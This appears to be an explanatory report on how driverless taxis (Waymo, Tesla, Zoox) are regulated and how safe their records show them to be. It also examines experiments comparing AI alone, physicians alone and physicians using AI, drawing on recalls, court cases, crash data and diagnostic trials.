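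Restricting where the cars drive is the fastest response, because a company can do it within hours and without understanding the fault. On 20 April an empty Waymo taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. That day, Waymo used weather data and map changes to keep its taxis away from times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Passengers lose part of the service under such restrictions, and a map can only exclude hazards that somebody knows about. Waymo could have mapped the closures in Phoenix beforehand because they were planned, but it could not have mapped the police cars on Interstate 280.

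A software change can remove the cause of a problem, and the same change can be installed on every car. Waymo installed the school bus fix on all 3,067 vehicles in 12 days. An ordinary car recall takes much longer, because owners have to bring their cars to a dealer and some never do. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it had no other owners to notify, and it filed the recall more than three weeks after fixing the last car. When a company has already fixed all its own cars, a recall is mainly useful as a public record. Outsiders learned from Waymo's filing why the taxis were driving past school buses.

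But a software update that doesn't work also reaches every car. In mid-November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school bus update had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

The construction-zone update is harder to judge. Waymo listed 13 entries in April and May and 11 incidents in October and November. The rate per mile may have fallen, because the fleet had grown, but Waymo doesn't publish how far its taxis drove on freeways in each period. The DMV evidently didn't think a lower rate would be enough.

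### Whether the hazard was imminent

Waymo's objection to the DMV's wording is reasonable, since none of the 11 incidents in the autumn caused a collision or an injury. The company called them "largely isolated incidents", and it often cites its crash record.

That record can't settle the question, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Eleven incidents without a collision are also weak evidence. If one in five such incidents led to a collision, there would still be a 9 percent chance of seeing none in 11. And a car that hits a road worker at freeway speed will probably kill the worker, so even a much lower collision rate would matter.

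This reflects a disagreement about what "safe" means. Koopman and Widen describe two definitions. Under "positive risk balance", which Waymo and Cruise have both promoted, a driverless car is safe if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would. Under ISO 26262, the main engineering standard for safety in road vehicles, safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and engineers examine each hazard separately. NHTSA takes a similar approach. It treats a behaviour as a defect if it can link that behaviour to a pattern of harm, and historically it has not excused a defect because of a good overall record.

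The DMV's decision fits the second definition, which is better for deciding whether to order a correction. Fewer crashes in the city don't make a road crew on Route 101 any safer. The first definition is more useful for deciding whether a fleet should stay on the road at all, and the DMV did let Waymo's taxis stay on city streets.

Koopman and Widen also point out that a human driver normally decides whether conditions are suitable for driving. A driverless car has to keep itself within its operational design domain and respond safely if something unexpected takes it outside. Waymo's taxis sometimes failed at both in construction zones, entering a closed lane and then continuing at speed. The same paper lists earlier cases in which driverless taxis got stuck in wet concrete or dragged downed power lines along a street.

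California understandably treated Cruise much more harshly than Waymo, because a Cruise car had badly injured someone and the company had left out the most important fact about the crash. The DMV depends on companies for most of what it knows about their cars, so it can't safely restrict a fleet to certain roads if it doesn't trust the company to report what happens there. Waymo had reported its faults in some detail, even if its corrections fell short.

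### Federal rules for cars without drivers

The DMV can restrict driverless cars only in California. Nationally, NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. It also collects crash reports, but these don't cover a taxi that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complains that there is no clear standard for which incidents companies must report, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

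Federal safety standards mainly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The standards contain no driving test because regulators expected a licensed person to drive.

NHTSA now plans to identify "behavioral competencies" that a driverless car must have and to create tests for them, according to Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective standards that let a manufacturer know with certainty whether a vehicle passes. Officials plan to start by asking the public and the industry for comments, and they aim to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA is also helping to fund a $5 million expert group, led by an industry consortium linked to SAE, to gather data for a national standard.

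Such tests would be useful, but a single test before a car goes on sale would miss some of the faults described above. The school bus fault appeared in an update, so a taxi that had passed in July could have failed in September. The FDA faces a similar problem with medical software, and requires the maker of the eye test to submit changes above a certain size before release. Waymo changes its software far more often, and waiting for each review would delay safety fixes too. An alternative would be to have companies rerun the tests on every version and let NHTSA inspect the results.

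NHTSA is removing rules that assume a human driver while it works on the tests. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no person will drive. The proposal would also change some test procedures and stopping-distance requirements, and require brake warnings that all occupants can see (Hawkins, 2026, *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis*). The proposal would particularly help Tesla, whose two-seat Cybercab has no pedals or steering wheel. The agency also wants to drop or amend the rules on mirrors, windscreen wipers and gear shifters.

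Until the standards change, a company can apply for an exemption. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted Amazon's Zoox the first exemption for a commercial driverless taxi service. Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel, and passengers sit facing each other. The exemption lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Reason. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, and it still needs state and local approval to charge for them.

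### The dispute over looser rules

The industry's strongest argument is about equipment. A brake pedal that nobody will press adds to a car's cost without making it safer, and Morrison says that the new rules will keep the same performance requirements while removing restrictions on design. Supporters also argue that delaying driverless cars may lead to more deaths if the delay brings no safety benefit. Reason reports that cyclists, disability rights groups and road safety organisations backed Zoox's application. Blind people, for example, can't drive, so they lose nothing if a car has no steering wheel.

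But if a driverless car without controls stops in front of a fire station, a firefighter can't get in and drive it away. Morrison has told companies that their cars must stop interfering with emergency crews, who don't bring extra people to move them. A car without pedals would have to get out of the way by itself or with remote help.

Critics mostly object to the lack of evidence. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, said there was "no data behind the promises" in Zoox's application. This objection is hard to dismiss, since Waymo's competitors publish little about their mileage. NHTSA could have required Zoox to publish its mileage as a condition of the exemption, which would be little burden for the company.

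Truck drivers' groups have similar complaints. In Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Todd Spencer, who leads an association of independent truckers, accuses the industry of fighting "even minimal transparency and accountability". Federal regulators recently allowed driverless trucks to use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on the shoulder, and the developer Aurora plans to have 30,000 of these trucks on American highways by 2030. Spencer's members could lose their jobs to them, but trucks also spend much of their time on freeways, where they will encounter the same cones and closed lanes as Waymo's taxis.

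Reason, a magazine that generally favours deregulation, worries instead that NHTSA may end up favouring Zoox, the first company to get an exemption, over its rivals if it builds its rules around that company. NHTSA has said that its oversight will "evolve as Zoox's technology advances".

NHTSA may drop the old equipment rules years before it has a test of how the cars drive. In the meantime it relies on recalls and investigations, which start only after something has gone wrong in traffic. Morrison says the agency acts quickly when it sees unsafe behaviour, but in November 2026 California banned Waymo from its freeways eight days before Waymo filed the federal recall. NHTSA hopes a national standard will replace the state rules, which would spare companies from dealing with a different regulator in each state. If the standard also took away the states' power over permits, California could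 no longer stop a fleet as it stopped Cruise.

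## Tesla's move from supervised driving to driverless taxis

Tesla sells its customers a Level 2 driving system, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, that they must supervise. It also runs unsupervised taxis, with nobody at the wheel, on a modified version of the same software. Because the software is so similar, comparing the two shows how much depends on the supervisor.

### What the driver has to do

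FSD steers, brakes, changes lanes and follows a route through city traffic. Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, mostly keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front. With both, the driver must correct the car's mistakes, often without warning.

Early versions of Autopilot checked the driver's attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. Newer Teslas also use a cabin camera to track where the driver is looking. Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of evidence for European regulators, covers an exemption that would let FSD skip some requests to hold the wheel on highways.

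The same summary reports more than 230,000 tests at places such as traffic lights, roundabouts and crosswalks in six European cities. None led to a safety-critical event, and FSD passed over 99 percent of them, but this reliability makes the driver's job harder.

*The mock civil trial for a hypothetical crash* (Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the expert evidence on why drivers are poor supervisors. Monitoring demands too little of people to keep them alert, and they can start to miss more of what happens after about 30 minutes. Drivers also oversimplify what the car can do. If their car always brakes for the car ahead, they may assume it will brake for anything in the lane. When it does something unexpected, the shock can make them steer too sharply.

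Even an alert driver may have too little time to take over. Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h, two seconds (about 44 metres) behind a truck, and the truck swerves at the last moment around an object in the lane. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes hard needs about 53 metres to stop, so the driver can avoid the object only by steering around it. Someone driving without automation would have the same two seconds, but a Level 2 car may speed up when the truck leaves the lane, and a driver who has stopped paying attention must first work out what is happening.

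### The 2018 crash in Japan

On 29 April 2018, several motorcyclists were waiting for help after a collision in the fast lane of the Tomei Expressway in Yokohama. A Tesla on Autopilot approached behind another car, which changed lanes to avoid the wreck. The Tesla then accelerated into the wreck, killing one rider and injuring two others.

A Japanese criminal court convicted the driver of a Tesla of negligent driving causing death and injury. The court did not decide whether Autopilot was defective, because it was unclear whether the system had malfunctioned or reached a design limit. A driver using a Level 2 system has to watch for both malfunctions and design limits.

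The dead rider's family then sued Tesla in California. They argued that inattention and drowsiness had led the driver to rely too much on the system, and that the system was defective because it judged attention only by the position of the driver's hands. The court dismissed the case because it considered Japan the better place to hear it.

Kitazaki and colleagues staged a mock trial at Meiji University in December 2022 to see how a Japanese civil court might treat such arguments. In the hypothetical case, a driver had used a Level 2 system for about two hours and felt a little sleepy. A truck ahead swerved, revealing an object on the road. The car accelerated, and the driver lost control while trying to avoid the object.

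The mock court, whose judgment has no legal force, found no defect in the design because the car met existing standards and no rule required protection against drowsiness. It found that the manufacturer's warnings were inadequate and that the dealer had not explained the system properly. The driver bore 60 percent of the responsibility, so the two companies had to pay $107,000 of the $268,000 claimed. The court accepted that drivers naturally lose alertness but held that this did not reduce their duty.

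### The Florida verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a real jury also divided the blame. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent at fault for a bystander's death. Tesla owes about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The $243 million total is high for a company found one-third at fault because punitive damages are added to compensation as a punishment.

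In November 2026 Tesla was still asking a federal appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla, arguing that such large awards discourage useful innovation and that the court should at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. The victims' side answers that McGee had a misleading picture of Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

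McGee was plainly reckless, but that doesn't determine how much of the blame is Tesla's. A company that sells a system for people to supervise can expect some of them to look away, and the name, warnings and monitoring it chooses affect how many do.

### What the supervised crash record measures

American carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, counts nearly 4,000 such reports from Tesla, about 85 percent of the industry's total. Tesla had a record 236 crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with these systems than other carmakers' customers do, so the totals don't show that its system is worse.

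Outsiders learn little from Tesla's individual crash reports. In virtually all of them, Tesla withholds the crash description, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, as confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions. Lambert has identified some of the fatal crashes by matching the remaining details, such as the city, time and car's speed, with local news.

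Tesla advertises that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. It acknowledges that its estimate of the American average rests on assumptions about unreported crashes and on data collected in different ways. It considers a comparison with manually driven Teslas more reliable. That comparison avoids some of these problems, but drivers choose when to use FSD, and they may take over where driving is hardest.

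More importantly, both comparisons measure the software and the driver together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 50,000 miles and drivers correct 19 out of 20. The cars would then crash once every million miles, which would look excellent, but without the drivers they would crash 20 times as often. Even billions of supervised miles may therefore not show whether the software is safe by itself.

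### From safety monitors to empty front seats

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys, invited passengers and a safety monitor in each car. The monitor sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. According to ArenaEV, this arrangement moved the taxis into the federal reporting category for higher levels of automation. The monitor still supervised the driving, with a view of the road and a duty to intervene. Within weeks, videos showed taxis braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that NHTSA contacted Tesla about the videos.

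On 22 January 2026 Tesla began removing the human monitors from its taxis. The taxis had driven 380,000 miles without them by late July and a million by early September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). By 18 October the total was 3.1 million miles across Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's permit rules still require a monitor.

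Tesla announced on 2 December that its taxis had passed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the figure may include miles driven with a monitor. If it doesn't, the taxis must have averaged more than double their late-October weekly mileage since then, which is possible because the service was growing fast.

Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026) reports 1,556 by 25 November, more than half of them Cybercabs. They may not all carry passengers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Tesla now has more vehicles registered in the state than Waymo, but Waymo's taxis had driven almost 90 times as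 many driverless miles by June as Tesla's had by mid-October.

### The taxis' crashes

Tesla used to withhold descriptions of its taxi crashes too, but they became public in May 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by an analyst sceptical of Tesla, reports that federal data listed 43 crashes by late November, 19 with monitors and 24 without.

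Most of the taxis' crashes were minor. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports a median speed before impact of 1 mph and no highway crashes. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* (2026) compares the taxis' first 14 crashes with Tesla's own figure for human drivers. This comparison probably makes the taxis look more dangerous than they are, because people rarely report a bump at walking pace.

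Tesla's taxis had one crash per 42,000 driverless miles up to late July and about one per 100,000 afterwards. The number of driverless crashes rose from nine in the three months to July to 15 in the next two, but mileage rose faster. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because there were so few crashes and some late reports may still be to come, but it doesn't support Motorhead's conclusion that the taxis' record got worse in August and September.

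In five of the 43 crashes, a remote employee was driving the taxi. The collisions happened at 9 mph or less, and the objects hit included a metal fence, a tree stump and a dumpster. Motorhead found no crash of this kind in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. In four of the five cases, the taxi had stopped or couldn't continue before the employee took over. A Level 4 car may need help after it has stopped safely, so remote driving doesn't by itself disqualify Tesla's taxis from that level. But a remotely driven taxi isn't unsupervised, and Tesla doesn't disclose how often its employees take over, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*.

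In October 2026, NHTSA also opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's taxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, 2026). The petition includes three videos as evidence but lists no crashes.

### Testing the claim of zero injuries

Tesla's website claims that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since the service began in mid-2025, KEDT reports. The figures behind the claim cover only taxis without a monitor on board, from 22 January to 18 October 2026. Before that, two crashes with monitors on board injured people, one of whom went to hospital. Tesla first reported that person's crash, in July 2025, as property damage only and corrected the report that December.

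Even for the driverless miles, Tesla's count of zero injuries includes only collisions in which the taxi made the first contact, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Tesla names one case it left out, in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a taxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Leaving this case out of a count of injuries that the taxis caused is reasonable.

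A September case in Dallas is harder to dismiss. A taxi drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. Tesla filed it as a minor injury with hospitalisation, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The entry doesn't record whether a monitor was on board. If no monitor was, Tesla's figure of zero depends on rejecting the passenger's account or on not counting a pothole as a collision.

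Tesla also estimates how many collisions human drivers would have caused over the same 3.1 million miles. The last column, from a Poisson calculation, gives the chance that a fleet no safer than those drivers would have had none:

| Type of collision | Tesla's count | Expected of human drivers | Chance of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Airbag opened | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
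| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is almost no evidence of safety yet. The zero for injuries looks like much stronger evidence, but its strength depends on the human benchmark. Tesla's estimate of the human rate works out to 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's benchmark for Austin. At the lower IIHS rate, human drivers would have about 4.4 injury crashes over the distance Tesla's fleet drove, regardless of fault. If both hospital cases count, Tesla had two injury crashes, and a fleet with that human rate would have two or fewer about 18 percent of the time.

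Tesla's taxis may well be safer than human drivers, but 3.1 million miles are too few to show it under the stricter benchmark. Outsiders can now read the crash descriptions, but they still have to rely on Tesla for the mileage.

### Who is responsible for watching

Tesla also tests Cybercabs with steering wheels and human test drivers in places where it has no permit for driverless cars. AutoGuide lists four crashes of these test cars in September 2026, including one at 53 mph in Philadelphia and two with injuries. They appear in the federal data as Level 2 crashes, with no descriptions, and aren't counted in Tesla's figure of zero. Four crashes of Cybercabs in the Austin taxi service appear in the data for higher levels of automation. The Cybercab is in both sets because a test driver is responsible for watching the test cars but not the taxis.

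An SAE level describes how the person and the car divide the work of driving, so better software alone doesn't raise it. However well FSD drove, it would stay at Level 2 as long as Tesla required the customer to watch. It therefore wouldn't count as an unsupervised system, even if the customer couldn't supervise it well in practice.

The software used by the radiologist who has four seconds per image counts as unsupervised because the hospital's schedule rules out a proper check of any image. A driver, by contrast, can see the road and has working controls and usually enough time to use them. A tired driver can also switch the system off or stop for a rest. The two cases are closest when a car has driven faultlessly for two hours and then leaves its driver two seconds to react. Even then, the driver may face prosecution for failing to supervise.

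Tesla plans to deliver the first Cybercabs to private owners in five Texas cities in December 2026, for $29,990 plus $299 a month. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so its owners will ride as passengers, while the owner of a Model Y with FSD must still watch the road.

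## Experiments comparing AI alone with doctors who use AI

Tesla's record for supervised driving measures the software and the driver together. In medicine, researchers can measure the AI and the doctor separately by giving the same cases to doctors alone, to AI alone and to doctors who use the AI. On average, experiments don't support the usual argument for decision aids, which is that a person and an AI catch each other's mistakes and so make fewer errors together than the AI would alone. People usually do better with AI than without it, but where the AI is better than the person, adding the person tends to make the results worse.

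### Where combinations gain and lose

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and each experiment reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as reading scans and spotting fake hotel reviews, the researchers expressed every difference in performance in standard deviations.

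In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI, such as chatbots, using almost entirely new studies. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
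| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The −0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the figure means that the average combination of person and AI scored at about the 36th percentile of the scores that the better of the two achieved alone.

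Comparing the combination with the better of the people or the AI alone is a little unfair to the combination, because researchers can see afterwards which scored higher, while a hospital has to choose beforehand. But this matters mainly when the two are about equally good, and the 2024 analysis found the largest losses when they were not. The combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI when the AI was better alone, and 0.46 above the people when the people were better alone. Combinations also scored 0.27 below the better of the two on tasks with a fixed set of options, which include many medical decisions, such as whether to call a patient back. On tasks such as writing they scored 0.19 above it, though chance could explain that gain.

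One team in the 2024 analysis used the same set-up for several tasks, and its results show the pattern. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both at identifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People alone identified 81 percent of the birds, and with the AI they reached 90 percent. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time. With the AI they reached 69 percent, which was worse than if they had accepted all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

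### Doctors with a chatbot

The best-known medical experiment of this kind is Goh and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases either with their usual reference sources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The physicians, 26 fully trained and 24 still in training, had an hour for up to six cases, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the diagnosis, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

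Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, since the 95 percent interval runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with a wide interval of 2 to 30 points. The physicians with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial didn't measure which.

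The same group got a better result when it tested decisions about patient care instead of diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. These questions have no single right answer, so they are more like the writing tasks on which human-AI combinations did better in the 2024 analysis.

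Another team thought the way physicians used the chatbot was to blame. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes the team's test of a version of GPT-4 built for more structured collaboration. The clinician and the AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, average accuracy was 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 percent when the clinician did, and 75 percent with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, though the difference from the two collaborating groups was not statistically significant. Better design seems to recover much of the accuracy that physicians lost in the 2024 trial, but there is still no sign in these results that the clinicians made the AI's answers more accurate.

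### Radiologists and shared evidence

Radiologists often have information about the patient that the software lacks, so they have a better chance of improving on it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without background information about the patient. A 2024 analysis of the data, by the same four researchers and others, covers 140 radiologists. The background information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

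Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have pneumonia and that a shadow on the X-ray makes the odds of it four times as high, which raises the probability to 31 percent. If the AI also flags the image because of a separate clue of equal strength, the probability rises to 64 percent. But if the AI has reacted to the same shadow, the probability is still 31 percent. A radiologist who treats the AI's warning as independent evidence then counts the shadow twice. Giving the AI too little weight lowers the estimate, but there is no reason for the two mistakes to cancel out in any particular patient.

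Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and only rarely to a person with AI help. The Lithuanian clinics that use ChestLink for health checks divide cases in a similar way, with the software clearing normal X-rays and a doctor reading the others. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work, though the analysis can't show that the division was the cause.

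The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram in breast screening, where two normally read every one. Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. According to an interim report in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44 percent fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other.

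Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so a better test than the number found is how many cancers appear between one screening and the next, since these include the ones that screening missed. In results from about 106,000 women, published in 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, but doing fewer readings doesn't seem to have led to many more missed cancers.

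In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, and radiologists made the final decisions. The AI aided those decisions and determined whether a second radiologist would read the mammogram. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it is good evidence for replacing the second reader but provides little evidence about replacing both, which Vara's European certificate allows for normal mammograms.

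### AI alone against doctors in 2026

Most of the chatbot experiments above used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Microsoft tested newer models in a study that *Science* published on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians got 36.1 percent right with reference materials and about 22 percent without them, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). On 325 cases that were more typical, from patients admitted through an emergency department, the system scored 80.3 percent and the physicians 46.8 percent.

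*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in an earlier version of the study. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the doctor or AI has asked for, and another model grades the diagnosis. In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five members of a medical panel. For example, one argues against the leading diagnosis, and another vetoes expensive tests that would add little.

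In that earlier version, 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience got 20 percent of cases right, and the best of them got 41 percent. They weren't allowed to search the internet, which made the comparison rather unfair. The 2026 study is fairer because it let physicians use textbooks and the internet, Lapid reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. But they still worked alone, and a hospital would normally pass cases this hard to specialists or a team. The comparison included neither, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

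Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9 percent of the difficult cases right, about four percentage points less than the full system. The panel helped mainly by ordering cheaper tests, which cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400. In the emergency cases, the panel made no significant difference to accuracy or cost.

The diagnoses recorded for the emergency cases may be unreliable. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed 71 of them and corrected 13. If the others were equally unreliable, nearly one in five of the "right" answers would be wrong. That would affect the scores of both the AI and the physicians, so it probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 30 points, but it makes the exact figures doubtful.

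Microsoft reported no results for doctors who used MAI-DxO. Its results show that the system beat generalists working alone, but not whether a doctor reviewing its answers would have corrected its mistakes or added new ones. The 36 percent figure doesn't settle this, because a reviewer only has to recognise which of the system's answers are wrong, not solve the case from nothing. That may be easier, or nearly as hard if the wrong answers are convincing.

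In a smaller study, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, gave the records of 76 real emergency cases to two experienced physicians and to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. Using the notes taken when the patient arrived, the model reached the right or a very close diagnosis in 67 percent of cases and the physicians in 55 and 50 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*. Two physicians are too few to represent the profession, but the records had not been tidied or completed for the test. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that none of those involved think the results support replacing doctors.

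### When a reviewer reduces errors

A reviewer reduces errors only by correcting more of the AI's mistakes than the reviewer adds. Suppose a doctor corrects 40 percent of the AI's wrong decisions but also overrides 2 percent of its right ones by mistake. The effect of this doctor on 1,000 decisions depends on how good the AI is:

| AI's errors | Errors the doctor corrects | Errors the doctor adds | Errors left after review |
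|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row. Review prevents 22 errors with the weakest AI but adds 12 with the best. In general, the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but changes a share *s* of its right answers to wrong ones. Review helps when *ce* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*). For this doctor, that means review helps when the AI makes more than about 48 errors in 1,000 cases.

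Counting errors this way gives them equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad. If the 8 errors the doctor corrects in the last row are missed tumours and the 20 new ones are unnecessary scans, the review is well worth having. A hospital might therefore want a doctor to check only the AI's "normal" results, where the worst errors are. With the eye test and ChestLink, doctors instead see the patients the software has flagged.

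Automation bias can lead a doctor to accept a wrong suggestion from software or overlook something the software didn't mark, so reviewers correct a smaller share of errors. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to address it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to about 45 percent.

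By the rule above, review by even the very experienced group would have reduced errors only if the AI was wrong in more than about 28 percent of cases. This figure probably understates the value of their review, because the grades form a scale and a small disagreement may not change the patient's care. Still, the result shows that experience only partly protects against automation bias. The bias may also be worse in ordinary work than in an experiment with many planted errors, because doctors, like drivers, probably check less when the software is seldom wrong.

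Doctors also add errors by rejecting correct advice, as the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues tended to do. Warning doctors about automation bias could make this worse, because a doctor who becomes more suspicious of all advice will reject more right suggestions as well as more wrong ones. Reviewers need a way to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Explanations from the AI might help, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, although that comparison was exploratory.

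The best way for a doctor to tell a wrong suggestion from a right one is to have information the AI lacks. A doctor can feel a patient's abdomen, remember last year's visit or notice that someone is too frightened to mention a symptom. Background information did help the radiologists, but it helps only if the doctor uses it in the cases where it matters and accepts the AI's answers in the rest. The advantage also shrinks if a hospital gives the AI the same records. A doctor who has only the image and the AI's output, and who reads such images less accurately than the AI, will probably do more harm than good by overriding it.

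### From test cases to patients

In most of these experiments, someone had already done part of the doctor's work. Goh and colleagues used written case summaries, and even o1-preview relied on a nurse to examine the patient and decide what to write down. These "AI alone" results measure how well the AI reasons from information that people collected. A system working without a doctor would also have to get that information from patients, some of whom are confused, in pain or unable to describe what is wrong.

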